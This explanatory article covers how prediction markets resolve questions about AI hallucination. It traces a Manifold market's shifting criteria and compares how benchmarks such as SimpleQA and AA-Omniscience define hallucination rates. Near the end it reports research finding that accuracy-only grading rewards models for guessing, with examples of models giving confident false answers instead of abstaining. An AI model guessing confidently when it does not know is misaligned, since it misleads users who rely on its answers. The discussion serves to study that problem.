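# Resolving Forecasts About Vaguely Defined AI Properties

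## How a forecasting question about AI gets settled

People answer a forecasting question by giving a probability, a number or a date for something that has not happened yet. Websites such as Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi collect the answers, publish a combined figure, and later compare it with what happened. Many of their questions are about artificial intelligence (AI), such as which company will have the best model, when an AI system will count as "general", and whether chatbots will stop making things up. People then cite the percentages in arguments about AI safety and policy.

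Polymarket and Kalshi are prediction markets, where people bet real money on outcomes. Manifold is also a prediction market, but its users bet a play currency called mana. On Metaculus, which is not a market, members enter probabilities and earn points for accuracy. On all four, a resolver must eventually decide what happened. The resolver can be a person, the site's staff, a vote or a program, and forecasters call the decision the resolution.

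A forecasting question is easy to resolve when an official body publishes the answer. It is harder when the answer depends on a word like "hallucination", the usual name for a false or unsupported statement that an AI model presents as fact. Two careful people can read the same chatbot's answers and disagree about whether it has stopped hallucinating.

### From headline to outcome

The headline of a forecasting question is the short line that people read and quote, such as the invented example "Will AI chatbots stop hallucinating by the end of 2027?" Beneath it, the author writes the resolution criteria, the rules for whether an outcome counts as yes or no. In this example, the answer might count as yes if, on or before 31 December 2027, any publicly available chatbot gives false answers to fewer than 1% of the questions in a named test.

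Operationalisation means replacing a vague idea with something people can observe or count. Even this short rule contains choices that a reader of the headline would not guess. One chatbot is enough for the question to resolve as yes, although the headline uses the plural, and that chatbot can give one false answer in 150. A chatbot that answered "I don't know" to every question would also pass.

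Polymarket's rules for every market include a deciding source, an end date and a treatment of edge cases. Polymarket tells traders to read the rules because the title only describes the question. Metaculus compares its criteria to a legal contract. The background text on a Metaculus question page is informational, and the criteria override it if they conflict.

Once forecasting opens, people on a market trade contracts that pay $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Kota (2026) explains in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* that a trader who thinks the event is more likely than the price implies has a reason to buy. This is why people read a price of 30 cents as a probability of 30%. On Metaculus, members enter a probability directly and can revise it until the question closes.

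When the deadline passes, or earlier if a chatbot meets the criteria, the resolver looks at the evidence and records the outcome. Winners collect their money or points. Anyone who thinks the outcome is wrong can object, though only Polymarket gives its traders a formal way to do so.

Sometimes no outcome fits, and the platform cancels the question so that no forecast earns a score. This is generally called annulment, but Metaculus uses two labels. Its administrators resolve a question as "Ambiguous" when the facts are unclear, for instance because the expected data source has vanished, and as "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question didn't account for them. If the publisher of the named test closed before anyone had tested the 2027 chatbots, the invented question would probably resolve as Ambiguous. If companies had by then replaced chatbots with another kind of product, it might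 resolve as Annulled.

### Who decides

On Manifold, the person who wrote the question usually decides how it resolves. Creators may use their own judgement, which Manifold says allows questions such as "Will I enjoy participating in the Metaverse in 2023?" Moderators overturn a creator's decision only in exceptional circumstances. In its moderator guide, Manifold limits this to blatant errors, where everyone agrees that the result contradicts the criteria. A decision that someone could defend, "even if poorly", stands. Creators may bet on their own markets. If a creator profits heavily from an ambiguous resolution, moderators are supposed to give them a warning and the benefit of the doubt the first time, unless the fraud is very obvious. Only moderators and staff can cancel a market, which means resolving it "N/A" and returning the mana.

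Metaculus staff decide how its questions resolve. In its *question writing* guide, Metaculus tells authors not to reserve the power of resolution for themselves or give it to another member. Staff also reject questions that would take them more than about fifteen minutes to resolve, unless they think the question is important enough to justify the work. Nobody can read and grade several hundred chatbot answers in that time, so the limit pushes authors to base questions about AI behaviour on figures that somebody else has already published. For a few questions of exceptional importance, Metaculus appoints a Resolution Council, a named person or group with authority to decide. In its competition rules, Metaculus reserves the final resolution to "its sole discretion", although it sometimes corrects mistaken resolutions.

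Polymarket has the most elaborate procedure. Anyone may propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750. If nobody objects within two hours, the proposal becomes final. An objector must post an equal bond, and the objection restarts the process with a new proposal. If someone disputes that proposal too, holders of the cryptocurrency UMA debate the evidence for a day or two and then vote for about 48 hours. A disputed resolution takes four to six days in total. According to the Polymarket Guide's *What is UMA?*, the voters have four options: no, yes, unknown (which splits the money evenly) and too early.

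Scott Alexander (2026) explains in *Mantic Monday* that voters stake their tokens and those on the losing side forfeit some of them to the winners, so everyone tries to vote with the majority. The designers are counting on the truth being the easiest thing for strangers to agree on, which is reasonable for a football score. But with a word like "hallucinate", voters have to guess how others will read it, and may profit more by voting according to that guess than according to their own reading. Holders of more tokens also have more votes. On Polymarket's separate US exchange, the company's own markets team decides instead, according to Shepstone's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*.

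Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, determines the outcome of each contract itself, using the contract's terms and the information source they name, according to its help page *Market Outcomes*. Shepstone describes a board committee, the Outcome Review Committee, that can rule on ambiguous cases, but only Kalshi can start a review, and traders have no formal right of appeal. If Kalshi considers an outcome impossible to resolve, it can settle at the last traded price. It did so in February 2026 after Cardi B danced and apparently mouthed lyrics in the Super Bowl halftime show, because it was unclear whether this counted as a performance. Holders of yes contracts got 26 cents on Kalshi and the full dollar on Polymarket.

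*Erin Lockwood parses the confusion over the winning bets on Time's Person* describes a dispute over bets on *Time* magazine's 2025 Person of the Year. People had bet $55 million on Polymarket and $19 million on Kalshi, on candidates including "AI" and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. The magazine chose the "Architects of AI", a wording nobody had foreseen. Both platforms ruled that "AI" had lost, but a bet on Huang won on Kalshi and lost on Polymarket. The platforms agreed on what the magazine had announced but not on whether naming a group counts as naming its members.

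### Combining and scoring the forecasts

Metaculus displays a community prediction, which is the median (the middle value) of its members' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. On a market, the price serves the same purpose. Metaculus gives an example with three forecasters over five days. Alex stays at 80% throughout. Bailey forecasts 60% for the first three days and then withdraws. Cedar joins on the second day at 20%. The community prediction is 70% on the first day, 60% on the second and third, and 50% on the last two. The question resolves yes.

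One common way to grade such a record is the Brier score. Write the outcome as 1 for yes and 0 for no, subtract it from the probability, and square the result:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

On the first day the community prediction scores (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09. The next two days score 0.16 each and the last two 0.25 each, for an average of 0.182. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 1. (Some sites add the squared errors for yes and no, which doubles every score.) For questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.108 for its community prediction. A forecaster would get about the same score by putting 67% on the correct answer every time.

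When forecasts are scored by squared error, a forecaster gets her best expected score by entering the probability she believes. Suppose she believes that yes has an 80% chance. If she enters 80%, her expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she enters 100% or 60% instead, her expected score worsens to 0.20.

The outcome in this formula is whatever the resolver entered. An 80% forecast on the invented chatbot question scores 0.04 if the resolver enters yes and 0.64 if they enter no. On a vague question, two reasonable resolvers might enter different answers, so forecasters have to predict how the resolver will judge the question as well as what the chatbots will do.

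### Precision and relevance

Forecasters use the clairvoyance test to catch vague questions. A question passes if someone who knew the whole future could answer it without asking what it means. Metaculus applies much the same standard, requiring that readers be able to agree, before and after the event, on whether the outcome satisfies the question's terms. One of its examples of a bad question is "When will the United States collapse?" It prefers to ask what score the country will get in a particular report on political freedom in 2050.

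*Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest*, a post on Alexander's blog, gives a similar example in stages. "Will Congress do a good job?" is hopelessly vague. "Will Congress's approval rating be above 40% on 1 December 2026?" is better. The best version uses the rating in the first update of the *New York Times* approval tracker after that date. A clairvoyant could answer that version immediately, but it is somewhat different from the original question, since a legislature can do good work and be unpopular.

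Precise resolution criteria can give a different answer from the one most people would give. Alexander writes that Polymarket defined an "invasion" of Venezuela as a military offensive intended to establish control over part of the country. In January 2026, US forces bombed Venezuela and captured its president, and the market resolved no. Many traders who had bet on yes felt cheated, though the ruling followed the text. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* says technicalities can cause the same problem on Metaculus. The commenter finds the average Manifold market far too vague, but adds that many people would not bother to ask a question if they had to meet Metaculus's standard.

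Vague questions cause problems that usually appear late. In 2016 two members of the effective altruism community, Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris, bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a cultured-meat dish for under $100 by the end of 2021. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant. According to *types of specification problems in forecasting*, they had to bring in an arbiter, who settled the bet by making the question more precise after the fact.

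### Drift and self-report

Clarifications or reinterpretation can also change what counts as yes after forecasting has begun, which is called criteria drift. In an example from Shepstone, Donald Trump mentioned China at a cryptocurrency summit, and Polymarket then clarified that the mention did not count. Under Polymarket's policy, clarifications cannot change the "fundamental intent" of a question. Metaculus administrators consider fairness to those who have already forecast, and are most willing to clarify a question when it has just opened.

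Source drift happens when a question's criteria stay the same but the benchmark, leaderboard or publication they rely on changes. One Polymarket question relied on a research institute's map of the war in Ukraine. According to Alexander, the map briefly showed a Russian advance that had not happened, hours before resolution, and the market resolved yes. The institute later called the edit "unapproved". A less obvious case would be an AI leaderboard whose owners switch to harder test questions halfway through the year. If a source becomes defunct or inadequate, Metaculus tries to replace it with a functional equivalent, unless the question rules that out.

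"Self-report" has two easily confused meanings. In author-judged resolution, the person who wrote the question decides its outcome, as when a Manifold user asks whether chatbots will have stopped hallucinating and later answers from personal experience. In developer-reported resolution, the outcome depends on what an AI company says about its own system, such as an error rate in the announcement of a new model. The main concern with an author is that they may be biased or interpret the question in a way others don't. A company has a product to sell and chooses which tests to run and publish.

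### Why behavioural words are harder than election results

Elections have officials who count votes and certify a winner, and news organisations that follow the count. For some US elections in 2025, Kalshi added a rule that let it settle markets using news networks' declarations of a winner after 48 hours without a retraction. It made the change while the markets were open, which is criteria drift by definition, but it expected little or no effect on outcomes because the methods nearly always give the same result.

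Political forecasting questions can also contain vague words. In June 2026, a $345 million Polymarket question about peace with Iran was disputed over whether an interim agreement could count as "permanent" (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). Words that describe AI behaviour have this problem and others.

Unlike winning an election, hallucination comes in degrees. A chatbot may make a false statement in one answer out of ten or one out of ten thousand, and the statement may be a slightly wrong birth year or an invented court case. Someone has to choose the rate at which the problem counts as solved and decide whether all errors weigh the same.

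A chatbot's hallucination rate also depends on who is asking. A pharmacist checking drug interactions and a student asking for the plot of a famous novel rely on different parts of the same model's knowledge. Someone trying to trick it will find errors that neither of them encounters. Web search changes the rate too, as do updates the developer makes without changing the product's name. The question "How often does this chatbot hallucinate?" can be answered only after someone specifies the questions, settings and version.

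No official body counts the false statements chatbots make, so whoever writes a forecasting question about them has to choose a substitute for an official count. This might be a benchmark score, a company's own figures, or the question writer's opinion of the chatbots on the day the question closes.

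## The Manifold market on whether hallucinations will be fixed

In 2023 the Associated Press asked researchers and executives whether chatbots would ever stop making things up. "This isn't fixable," said Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told an audience in Delhi that he expected the problem to be in "a much, much better place" within a year and a half to two years. O'Brien (2023) reported both remarks in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will*.

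SneakySly, a Manifold user, quoted Bender at the top of the description of Manifold's *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?*, a follow-up to a market on the same question for the end of 2025. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI system that writes a chatbot's answers.) SneakySly then promised to evaluate at the end of 2028 whether the problem "has been fixed or still exists" and to resolve the market yes or no accordingly. The original description contained no other criteria.

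Bender and Altman could both be right. Bender accepted that developers might tune the models to be right more often, but expected failures to remain in obscure cases where readers are less likely to notice them. Altman promised a large improvement but not a complete fix. A chatbot that made one-twentieth as many errors as chatbots did in 2023 would fit both statements, and SneakySly would have to decide whether to call the problem fixed.

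### Rules written in the comments

The oldest comments that Manifold shows under the market are requests for a definition. A trader called brubsby wrote that the question could mean at least four things: whether anyone could still get an LLM to say something untrue in 2029 (probably), whether AI would understand reality better than people do (possibly), whether it would recall all human knowledge perfectly (surely not), or whether developers would have restricted it to bland corporate statements (likely).

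SneakySly expected the answer to be "pretty clear cut" and quoted a definition from elsewhere, under which a model hallucinates when it "imagines" or "fabricates" information that does not correspond to the input. Read literally, this would count many correct answers as hallucinations, such as answering "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, because the question does not contain that information. SneakySly explained the term more narrowly as making up untrue facts in reply to a factual prompt, and excluded deliberate attempts to make the model say something false.

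Another trader, jonsimon, said that progress was certain but that "fixed" needed a line between success and failure. SneakySly replied that it would be a personal judgement "unless someone proposes a clear metric I could use". Asked by jonsimon how serious hallucinations were in GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, SneakySly rated them medium to small and mentioned that it occasionally made things up about obscure programming interfaces. After this reply, jonsimon switched from no to yes, expecting enough progress by the deadline to satisfy SneakySly.

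From that exchange, jonsimon learned that the judge was lenient, but nothing new about language models. The opening post of the LessWrong discussion *ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* warns that a hedge fund with a lot of money in such a market would research the author's past opinions.

SneakySly limited the scope for abuse by promising not to bet in the market or close it by surprise, and to post any reasons for discussion first. The market could resolve yes early if a new model made hallucinations "a non issue". This slightly favours yes, because any model released before the deadline can trigger it, while a no has to wait until the end of 2028.

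A trader called AdamK then asked how the market would resolve if ordinary users almost never saw hallucinations but experts could still provoke them with specially designed prompts. SneakySly answered that it would resolve no if "I personally can copy a prompt" that fits the established definitions and get a hallucination. AdamK thought this a very high bar, because somebody would always have such a prompt to share, even long after the models had stopped failing on ordinary ones. AdamK wrote that in machine learning each extra nine of reliability (from 90% to 99%, for instance) takes a technical leap, and that nobody should expect 100%.

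AdamK suggested measuring against GPT-4 instead, for example with a statement from OpenAI that its latest model hallucinated 99% less often. SneakySly agreed that such a claim should resolve the market to yes, since it would be "essentially solving the problem", then asked whether traders would also accept a yes if someone posted a reputable article showing a reduction of 95% or more. The thread ends with the 95% rule still a proposal.

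A 95% reduction would leave five times as many hallucinations as a 99% reduction. If GPT-4 hallucinated in 20% of its answers, the rate would fall to 1% in the first case and 0.2% in the second. The 95% threshold makes the 99% one almost irrelevant, because journalists would report a 99% claim from OpenAI and their articles would count toward the lower threshold. SneakySly did not define "reputable" or name a baseline for the 95% figure, though the context suggests GPT-4.

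All of this was in the comments by November 2024. The next clarification came in May 2025, after the trader retr0id declined to bet much without a precise definition of "LLM". SneakySly replied, "I mean the full product like ChatGPT", and added that a future GPT-6 that didn't hallucinate would qualify. Manifold then added an AI-written summary of this reply to the market's description. The summary lists web search, knowledge bases and citation mechanisms as parts of the product that count. SneakySly hadn't mentioned any of these, but retr0id and AdamK had.

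In February 2026 that summary was still the only clarification in the description. A newcomer could learn from it that web search counts, but would have to look in the comments for the copied-prompt rule or either percentage. AdamK, who had proposed the 99% standard, later remembered it differently, as a yes if a model hallucinated about 1% as often as the original GPT-4 in regular use. SneakySly had instead written about what OpenAI claimed, and had added the easier 95% route. AdamK also proposed a threshold on SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions, but SneakySly had not replied by February 2026.

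This is criteria drift, and Manifold encourages it. The company's *Guidance for running a market* expects creators to clarify criteria that are too vague. Otherwise, traders would be left guessing until 2028. But each clarification makes some existing bets worth more and others worth less. A trader who bought no in 2024 because they believed a bare LLM would always hallucinate had a worse bet after May 2025, even if no model had changed. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Manifold Markets isn't very good* complains that subtle clarifications by authors can cause "huge swings in probability."

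### How one chatbot could earn both a yes and a no

SneakySly never withdrew the copied-prompt rule after accepting AdamK's standard, and the two can conflict. Suppose OpenAI announces a chatbot that hallucinates in 0.2% of ordinary answers, against 20% for GPT-4. That is a 99% reduction, so the market resolves yes under AdamK's standard. But if people ask the chatbot a million questions a day, about 2,000 of the answers will contain a hallucination. If someone posts one of those questions online and the chatbot hallucinates again when SneakySly copies it, the market resolves no under the copied-prompt rule. The exclusion of deliberate attempts to trick the chatbot doesn't apply, because the question was an ordinary one.

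OpenAI's own documents from December 2025 contain evidence for both sides. A system card is a safety report that a company publishes alongside a model. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking, with web browsing on, had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five areas, including law, tax and current events. A trader holding yes would quote that figure, but it is a rate, and SneakySly's rules concern reductions. A rate of exactly 1% would be a 95% reduction only if GPT-4's rate on the same prompts were 20%, and a 99% reduction only if GPT-4's rate were 100%.

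A trader holding NO could cite another part of the same card. When OpenAI's testers removed the images from a set of questions about images, they initially found the model more likely than its predecessors to invent an answer. They traced this partly to strict instructions such as "Only output an integer", which anyone can copy and which left the model no room to say that the image was missing. OpenAI also advised users, in its announcement of the model, *Introducing GPT-5.2*, to "double check its answers" for anything critical.

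### What the traders argued about

The dispute over the meaning of "LLM" was partly about whether hallucinations could be fixed at all. In retr0id's view, a product could make them rare by combining a model with web searches and knowledge bases, but the "raw" model would always be prone to them. AdamK replied that companies might not offer access to the raw model, and that in practice people would use models that look up and cite sources. The trader Mira had bought yes because of retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question.

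Another trader, MichaelM, held that hallucinations are simply part of LLMs. Someone answered that they are an artifact of how developers train the models, like the appendix in human anatomy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) later made a similar case in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that training and testing reward a model for guessing when it is uncertain, much as an exam rewards a student who never leaves a blank. If so, better incentives should reduce the problem. Bender makes a more fundamental objection, that LLMs "only ever make things up" and that when the text happens to be correct, "that is by chance". Someone who uses the word "hallucination" that way would resolve the market no at any error rate.

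Traders also disagreed about whether perfection was a fair standard when people make mistakes too. According to brubsby, every intelligent system has to simplify the world to think about it, so humans and machines will always hold some false beliefs. AdamK suggested comparing chatbots with search engines, which sometimes mislead people but let most of them find reliable information eventually. SneakySly rejected this because a chatbot could replace search and make a lot of money without any progress on hallucinations. AdamK answered that the comparison was about reliability, not money. SneakySly never set a human standard, so the market could still resolve no even if a chatbot made fewer false statements than a careful person.

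The other difficult case was a chatbot that still says false things but accurately marks them as uncertain. SneakySly considered this "a viable solution path" as long as the warnings were valid and the chatbot stayed useful, but ruled out a chatbot that hedged every statement. One trader thought accurate warnings would solve the whole problem, since a developer could add a filter that replaced each uncertain statement with "I'm not sure". But brubsby had worried earlier that SneakySly might mistake refusals and unfalsifiable platitudes for a solution.

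*Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots for Cancer* (Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao, 2025) describes an experiment in which clinicians checked six chatbots' answers to 62 questions about cancer, asked in Japanese. GPT-4 on its own answered every question and hallucinated in about 40% of its answers. When the researchers restricted it to material from Japan's National Cancer Center, it did not hallucinate, but it answered only 22 of the 62 questions.

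That looks like a 100% reduction from GPT-4, achieved by a system with a knowledge base and reported in a published article. Someone reading SneakySly's comments literally could have demanded a yes in September 2025. There are good reasons to refuse. The experiment covered one subject, the chatbot left almost two-thirds of the questions unanswered, and 22 answers are too few to establish a very low rate. A chatbot that hallucinated in one answer out of ten would give 22 answers without a hallucination about 10% of the time.

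The same researchers tested GPT-4 with Google results, which is closer to the product SneakySly has in mind. It hallucinated on 8 of the 62 questions, or 13%, about a third of the rate for GPT-4 alone. But it answered only 30 questions, and 27% of those answers contained a hallucination, about two-thirds of the rate for GPT-4 alone by the same measure. SneakySly's rules do not specify whether to measure hallucinations as a share of all questions or only of those answered.

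### What the price measured

The 2028 market stood at 58% in November 2024, 45% by December 2025, and 40% by February 2026, with 251 traders and about 89,000 mana traded by then. The price fell even though the May 2025 clarification had made a yes resolution easier. Traders may have become more pessimistic about the technology, come to expect a stricter verdict from SneakySly, or noticed the copied-prompt rule, but the price alone doesn't show which.

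Metaculus' *Will OpenAI release an LLM product or API that hallucinates 5x less* (2023) asked whether OpenAI would release a product by 30 June 2025 that hallucinated five times less than GPT-4 did at its release. That is an 80% reduction, well short of SneakySly's 95%. The community prediction was 80% in December 2024 but ended at 10%, and the question resolved no.

The Metaculus question had a number in its headline, so forecasters there at least agreed on how big the improvement had to be, and their sharp reversal is easier to interpret than the slow decline on Manifold. The resolver still needs results from testing both models on the same questions with the same definition of a hallucination, because a ratio means little without them.

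### The question based on Carlini's forecasts

The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, objects to vague predictions because nobody can refute them. His example is "AIs can never reason", which people can go on believing whatever happens, unlike a prediction that no AI will ever beat a human at Go. He wrote roughly thirty questions for readers to answer with probabilities or ranges, and decided that an "AI system" includes a model with internet access. Traders in SneakySly's market were still debating whether to count such models the following year.

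Someone copied the question about hallucinations to Manifold, where its headline is Manifold's *[Carlini questions] SOTA AI systems still regularly "hallucinate" incorrect solutions to problems* ("SOTA" means state of the art). A yes means the problem remains. The criteria define a hallucination as "making up something that's completely detached from reality", such as a citation to a book that does not exist, and exclude ordinary mistakes. "Regularly" means often enough that "it matters". The resolver will rely on good hallucination benchmarks if there are any, and otherwise mainly on whether the research community overall believes the problem still exists.

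This is clearly better than SneakySly's description because traders can read the definition and the order of evidence before betting. However, the headline mentions "incorrect solutions to problems", while the criteria exclude mistakes, which a wrong solution to a maths problem would usually be. Whether "it matters" depends on the use, since a hallucination rate that is harmless in a recipe app could be dangerous in a hospital. Someone also has to decide which benchmarks are good.

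The fallback to research opinion may be the weakest part, because researchers disagree about what "hallucination" means as much as traders do. Carlini (2025) agreed with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's remark that "hallucination is all LLMs do", which a respondent to his questions had cited. In SneakySly's market, jonsimon predicted that many researchers would call hallucinations a catastrophic problem "with their dying breath", even if the public was satisfied. Researchers in a survey could therefore say that the problem persists at an error rate that hardly anyone else would notice.

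In April 2025, the Manifold version stood at 61% for 1 January 2027 and 42% for 1 January 2030. It had only six traders, with 54 mana traded in total, so these percentages are little more than the opinions of a few people.

### The case for letting the author decide

Manifold's founders knew that a market's author could be dishonest or disagree with its traders. In the post that launched the site, James, one of the founders, argued that insisting on objective criteria was worse because it leads sites to ask narrow questions, like the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because he can see there. Many people want to know whether a problem is "fixed", and no existing statistic measures that.

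An author can also refuse a result that fits the wording of a question but not its intent. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion describes a Kalshi market on whether student loan debt would be forgiven. Its rules carefully defined broad debt relief, but they also required a law or an executive order. By the commenter's account, the government granted the relief by another route, and people who had correctly predicted it lost their money. SneakySly can avoid such an outcome. If someone presented the cancer chatbot as proof that hallucinations had been fixed, SneakySly could leave the market open on the grounds that the chatbot refused to answer most questions.

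The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz states this policy for his own markets in *Zvi's Manifold Markets House Rules*. If a description does not match the clear intent of the question, he will fix it as soon as someone points it out, and anyone who bets on the mismatch without raising it does so at their own risk. That works when the author and the traders share an idea of the intent, and it would have worked for the student loans. In SneakySly's market they disagree about the intent, since Bender, AdamK and brubsby each have a different idea of what fixing hallucinations would mean.

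Author judgement also depends on the author still being around in several years. If SneakySly has left Manifold by the end of 2028 and the criteria are unclear, moderators may wait a couple of months for a reply. After that, Manifold tells them to resolve the market only if three moderators all agree that the evidence clearly favours one interpretation, and otherwise to cancel it. They would have a one-line description, an AI summary and a set of comments in which SneakySly promised both a yes and a no for the same chatbot.

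## Hallucination benchmarks as the deciding measure

In a comment on Manifold, SneakySly proposed settling the hallucination market on a 95% reduction and added that benchmarks "would work as well if they get created". AdamK later suggested a rule based on one such benchmark, SimpleQA. The market would resolve yes once a model answered fewer than about 3% of the questions incorrectly while attempting more than half.

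A rule like this means SneakySly won't have to make a personal judgment in 2028. But the people who built the test have already decided what counts as a hallucination and how to convert error counts into a percentage, and these choices vary between benchmarks.

### What the benchmarks count

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. A paid trainer wrote each question with its answer, and OpenAI kept the question only if a second trainer independently gave the same answer. The trainers also tried each question on four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept only those that at least one model got wrong. Error rates on SimpleQA are therefore likely to be much higher than in everyday use.

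An AI grader compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response that contradicts the reference answer counts as incorrect even if the model hedges. This rule is stricter than SneakySly's position, which allowed false statements that a chatbot accurately marks as uncertain.

Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, runs a leaderboard that asks models to summarise articles using only the information in them. Vectara's own detection model scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the hallucination rate is the percentage of summaries that score below 0.5. The rate excludes articles that the model declined to summarise, and Vectara reports the share it did summarise as a separate "answer rate". A summary with ten invented details counts the same as a summary with one, if both score below 0.5.

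Vectara's test and SimpleQA can score the same statement in opposite ways. Suppose an article wrongly says that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899. A summary that repeats this date should pass Vectara's test because it is faithful to the article. A summary that gives the true date, 1889, should fail because the instructions forbid outside knowledge. SimpleQA would mark 1889 correct and 1899 incorrect.

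Kalai and colleagues note that researchers often call a statement an intrinsic hallucination if it contradicts the supplied text, and an extrinsic hallucination if it contradicts the training data or the outside world. Others would not call every false answer a hallucination. For example, *HalluLens* (2025), a rival benchmark, describes SimpleQA as a test of factuality.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. It has 6,000 questions on subjects including law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory, without web search, and the instructions tell them that it is better to abstain than to answer wrongly. An AI grader sorts the responses into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define the hallucination rate as follows:

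Hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The formula excludes correct answers, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, not how often its answers are wrong.

Artificial Analysis uses the same definition on its current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy there, at 79%. Its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, is 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly. Dividing that 12% by the 21% it did not answer correctly gives a hallucination rate of about 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

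Very small models also do well on this measure. LFM3-1.7B, with about 1.7 billion parameters, has a rate of 8%, and MiniCPM5-1B led an earlier 2026 version of the Artificial Analysis page at 1%. In a post about their paper, Kalai and colleagues suggest that this might be easier for a small model because one that has learned no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while a model that has learned some has to work out whether it has learned enough to answer.

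People easily misread the percentage. A DeepLearning.AI article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, describes it as incorrect answers divided by total answers, and reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 88%. Both figures cannot be shares of the same total. Under the actual definition, the model answered wrongly on 88% of the 46% of questions it didn't get right, or about 40% of all questions. That fits its reported net score of 13. A resolver who relied on the article would overestimate the model's share of wrong answers by more than a factor of two.

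### One hundred questions, two models

Suppose two models take the same 100-question test. Model A gets 60 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 30. Model B gets 80 right and 12 wrong, and abstains on 8. Neither gives a partially correct answer.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong ÷ all questions | 10% | 12% | A |
| Wrong ÷ attempted questions | 14.3% | 13.0% | B |
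| Wrong ÷ (wrong + abstained) | 25% | 60% | A |
| Right minus wrong (net score) | 50 | 68 | B |

People use "hallucination rate" for percentages with different denominators. AdamK's rule divides by all questions. Vectara divides by attempts, though it counts summaries instead of answers. AA-Omniscience divides by all the questions the model did not answer correctly.

Each measure suits a different purpose. To estimate the chance that a given answer is false, a reader should divide the number of false answers by the number of attempts, which slightly favours model B. A company that plans to send every abstention to a human expert may care more about the total number of false answers, and model A produces fewer. The AA-Omniscience rate shows how well a model recognises that it doesn't know something. Model B does very badly on it because the rate covers only the questions a model didn't answer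 correctly. Model B had just 20 of these, and it guessed on 12 of them.

A forecasting question asking whether "the hallucination rate" will fall below 20% would therefore resolve yes for both models if the resolver divided wrong answers by all questions or by attempted questions. It would resolve no for both under the AA-Omniscience definition.

Abstention is a problem for net scores too. A model that declined every question would score zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that this would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested in November 2025, because only three scored above zero. In practice, even the model that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions.

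### Applying the 3% rule

Models A and B both fail AdamK's rule, since they answer 10% and 12% of the questions incorrectly. The requirement to attempt more than half of the questions sensibly excludes chatbots that refuse most of them, like the cancer chatbot that answered only 22 of 62. But the rule would pass a model with 49 right answers, 2 wrong answers and 49 abstentions, and fail one with 96 right and 4 wrong, although about 4% of the answers given are false in both cases and the second model is far more useful.

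AdamK argued that 3% on SimpleQA was a good match for a model that hallucinated 1% as often as GPT-4, because OpenAI had chosen the questions to be hard for GPT-4. In the first published results, GPT-4o, a later model in the same family, answered 60.8% of the questions incorrectly. One per cent of that rate would be 0.6%, while 3% is a reduction of 95%, the figure SneakySly had proposed.

The threshold is also about as small as the test's own error rate. Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the questions and found real problems with 2.8% of them, such as ambiguous wording or reputable sources that disagreed. The grader also wrongly rejected 15 of this trainer's answers, another 1.5%. A model that made no mistakes could therefore be marked wrong on about 4% of the questions and fail the rule.

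Even so, a model may already have passed. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, lists a SimpleQA score of 97.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. At that score, at most 2.9% of its answers can have been incorrect, and it must have attempted nearly all the questions. The site marks all 44 of its SimpleQA results as self-reported and none as verified.

Such a high score probably required web search, which may have led the model to the same pages the trainers used. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues ran SimpleQA on four leading models at default settings that February. Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 71% right. Their scores imply that it got about 28% wrong, more than nine times AdamK's limit.

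SneakySly had said that search counts, so DeepSeek's figure would have supported a yes under AdamK's rule. Anyone who took the rule to be about what a model can answer without search would have said that no model was close to meeting it.

### Why grading by accuracy rewards guessing

Many benchmarks report only accuracy, the percentage of questions a model gets right. In a 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that these benchmarks reward guessing. For example, guessing a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. Of the ten widely used benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave some credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer containing a hallucination.

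Accuracy can be a misleading measure of hallucination. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's older o4-mini got 24% of questions right and 75% wrong, while its gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on the rest. The older model ranks higher on accuracy even though it gave almost three times as many false answers.

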